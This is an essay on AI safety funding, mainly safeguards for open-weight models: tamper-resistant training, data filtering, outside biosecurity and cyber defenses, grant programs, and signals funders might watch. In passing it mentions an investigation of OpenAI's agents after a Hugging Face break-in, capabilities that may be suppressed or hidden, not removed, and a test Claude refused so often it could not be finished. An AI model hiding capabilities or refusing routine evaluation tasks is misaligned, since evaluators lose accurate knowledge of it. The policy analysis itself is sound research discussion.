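Stephen Casper, an MIT researcher who led the survey of open technical problems, thinks making open-weight models safer may be the most important application of research on AI safeguards. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk for the research organization FAR.AI, Casper argues that current safety practices grew out of the problems of closed models, although powerful open models now come out every few weeks. Casper cites the use of open image generators to make child sexual abuse material as a harm that is already happening.

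*The Open-Weight Problem*, an explainer for people who work on policy, applies the argument to biological weapons. It argues that open weights deserve "at least as much attention" as what Anthropic and OpenAI do with their closed models, because fewer safeguards are available and fewer people study them. It recommends more funding for research on the early stages of training, when data is filtered.

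Neglect is a good argument for more research only if the research can succeed, and the record is mixed. Casper describes progress on tamper-resistant training as extremely limited despite a fair amount of work, but still sees relatively easy gains in open-weight safety overall. The results for filtering are better, though mainly for biological knowledge in small models. This suggests first funding experiments that would show whether filtering deserves much more money. A well-documented test on a large model would be expensive, but if it failed, it could save funders from spending years on a method that doesn't scale.

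### The case for defenses outside the model

OpenAI's early staff believed that making AI beneficial depended mainly on solving the technical problem of getting models to do what people intend. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba writes for the OpenAI Foundation that this work is still critical but "only one part of the puzzle." He compares AI to electricity, which at first caused fires and electrocutions. Better insulation helped, but so did circuit breakers, independent testing laboratories and building codes, which protected people whatever company had made the equipment.

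The most persuasive part of this argument is that a donor's money should do more good when it protects smaller and poorer organizations, which can't pay for their own computer security. Zaremba points out that large businesses can, and that AI companies already spend heavily on the safety of their models. In biology, the foundation favors defenses that don't depend on knowing which germ is coming, such as protective equipment and indoor air cleaning. These would also reduce the harm from natural epidemics, so the money wouldn't be wasted even if AI never helped anyone make a virus.

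Speed is the weak point of outside defenses. By Zaremba's own account, societies took millennia to become resilient to fire and decades to become resilient to electricity, while AI is changing within years. Funders can buy air cleaners, but they can't make thousands of hospitals install them quickly. The foundation also has close ties to OpenAI, and a developer benefits when others share the job of protecting people from its products. Still, Zaremba doesn't propose relying on outside defenses alone. The program's four initial areas include the safety of AI models, along with biology, computer security and the effects of AI on young people.

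### What funders and governments support

The largest recent commitments are for defenses outside the model. The OpenAI Foundation was finalizing more than $130 million in resilience grants when Zaremba's essay appeared, and it expected to invest over $1 billion across several programs in the following year. Some of that $1 billion will go to subjects other than AI safety, such as medical research.

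In September 2026, OpenAI promised another $1 billion for computer security. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) describes a program of AI tools, training and technical help that will start with operators of essential services in the United States. The News International's *OpenAI pledges $1 billion for cyberdefense as AI safety scrutiny mounts* (2026) reports that the money will be provided as subsidized access to OpenAI's tools.

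The British government is putting £100 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will look for new biological threats and try to speed up work on vaccines and treatments. According to *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026), OpenAI will contribute £100 million and Anthropic up to £100 million, in credits, model access and technical support, not cash. The announcement gave no start date for the lab and no timeline for the government's spending.

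Credits are useful for finding software flaws or analyzing genetic sequences, but they don't pay the volunteers who have to repair the software or the nurses who collect samples. Project Glasswing showed that this human work can be the slow part. A promise of $1 billion in credits may therefore do much less than $1 billion in cash. It also costs the company less than $1 billion if the company prices the credits well above what they cost to provide.

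Research on the models themselves gets money too. The same British package includes £120 million for UK AISI, which studies closed and open models, and Nvidia has pledged computing power worth $250 million to British AI safety research. Redwood Research, one of the two organizations that investigated OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face break-in, is funded by a $36 million grant from the foundation Coefficient Giving, as Stan reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026). That grant shows what outside money can do at the frontier, since OpenAI would otherwise have investigated only itself.

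Funding specifically for open-weight safeguards looks much smaller, although nobody seems to have added it up. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 per grant for safety research on open-weight models, in credits for the company's fine-tuning service. Public bodies also support some of the work. UK AISI took part in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, and Rosati and colleagues thank Canada's national science funding council, a Canadian research computing service and the American nonprofit Center for AI Safety, among others, for money or computing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists safer open-weight models as a research priority and calls managing their risks an area of mutual interest, because downloaded models cross borders easily. This agreement could help governments share costs, but it doesn't commit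 any of them to funding the research.

### Research that few people pay for

A company that makes its open model hard to misuse bears the full cost, while most of the benefit goes to others. Its product may also be slightly worse. Casper and colleagues conclude that private companies have limited incentives to develop strong safeguards for open-weight models, and that individual researchers face high risk for limited reward because someone can eventually undo whatever they build.

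Developers' documents are consistent with this. Documents for six of the ten most-downloaded families of open-weight language models from 2025 mentioned selecting training data for safety, sometimes in only a sentence or two. None of the documents for the ten families mentioned tamper-resistant training or releasing the model in stages. Casper and colleagues caution that a developer may use a method without reporting it. Their count is more than a year old, and Moonshot and Tencent have since announced data filtering. But even if developers are doing more than they report, other researchers can't learn from the unreported work.

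*Beyond the Binary* (2026) calls public and philanthropic funders pivotal for safeguards that keep working once weights are open. It also describes a growing market for tools that help businesses secure the open models they run. That market can prevent some accidents, because the businesses want the protection. It won't pay for safeguards against a person who downloads a model to misuse it, because the only customer would be that person, who doesn't want them. Public money is therefore most useful for research on deliberate misuse.

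Several useful experiments need neither a frontier model nor a new theory. One would give two models web search, only one of which had learned a dangerous subject, and compare them. The informed model might have a large advantage, since experts search better than beginners. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models. If the advantage turned out to be small, filtering training data would be much less useful for agents.

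Another experiment would try to improve a model's defensive hacking skills without improving its offensive ones. Thinking Machines Lab suggests training a model on skills such as detecting attacks and sorting alerts, then measuring how much defense and offense each gain. Researchers would also have to check that the offensive skills are absent rather than suppressed or hidden.

Legal protection for good-faith safety researchers would help, and a developer could offer it with a short public statement. Some major developers of open models don't promise not to take legal action against these researchers, and some use license terms or technical obstacles that discourage testing.

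### What should change the division

A funder can decide in advance which events would make it shift its funding. Otherwise it may explain away bad news or overreact to whichever model made headlines that week.

Research effort should shift toward outside defenses at once, and toward data filtering for future models, if a leading model's weights are confirmed stolen, an open-weight model reaches a fixed danger level in a worst-case fine-tuning test, or the open-weight lag clearly shrinks on private tests. Evidence about biology deserves particular attention because most measurements of the lag cover general ability or hacking. The nonprofit SaferAI found that the open model GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none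 of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks, while Claude refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it. If other groups get similar results with realistic laboratory tasks, biological defenses will need money sooner than the hacking figures alone suggest.

Other events would make hosted safeguards and research at closed developers more valuable. Chinese developers could stop publishing their best models, by choice or because chip controls leave them too far behind. One missed release would be weak evidence of this, since companies delay models for many reasons. It would be better evidence if six months passed without an open model reaching the level that closed models had at the start. Funders should still keep funding some outside defenses, because theft of model weights could end such a period without warning.

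Results about the measures themselves matter as much as news about openness. Filtering would deserve a much larger share if a filtered frontier-sized model still lacked a dangerous ability after outside experts had spent a serious budget trying to restore it. If they restored it in a weekend, funders should support other measures instead. Proofs of what can't work are useful for the same reason. Rosati and colleagues hope that their proof about defenses that slow down fine-tuning will steer researchers away from dead ends and toward changing how models are built or using cryptography. For outside defenses, funders should track how many users have installed a repair, since the number of flaws found can rise without making anyone safer.

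Total funding could also change suddenly. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public. Only some of that would go to AI safety, and Stan describes the figure as a projection, not a commitment. Chen (2026) notes in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* that Anthropic has since gone public. Chen also suspects that many safety funders hold so much of their wealth in AI that a crash in the companies' value would cut safety budgets everywhere at once. One commenter on Chen's questions wondered whether this would matter, since AI progress might slow too. It probably would matter for open weights, because a bankrupt developer's published models would keep working, as would any weights stolen from it during the collapse. Funders who rely on AI wealth could reduce this risk by paying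 for several years of slow work, such as disease monitoring and software maintenance, while they have the money.
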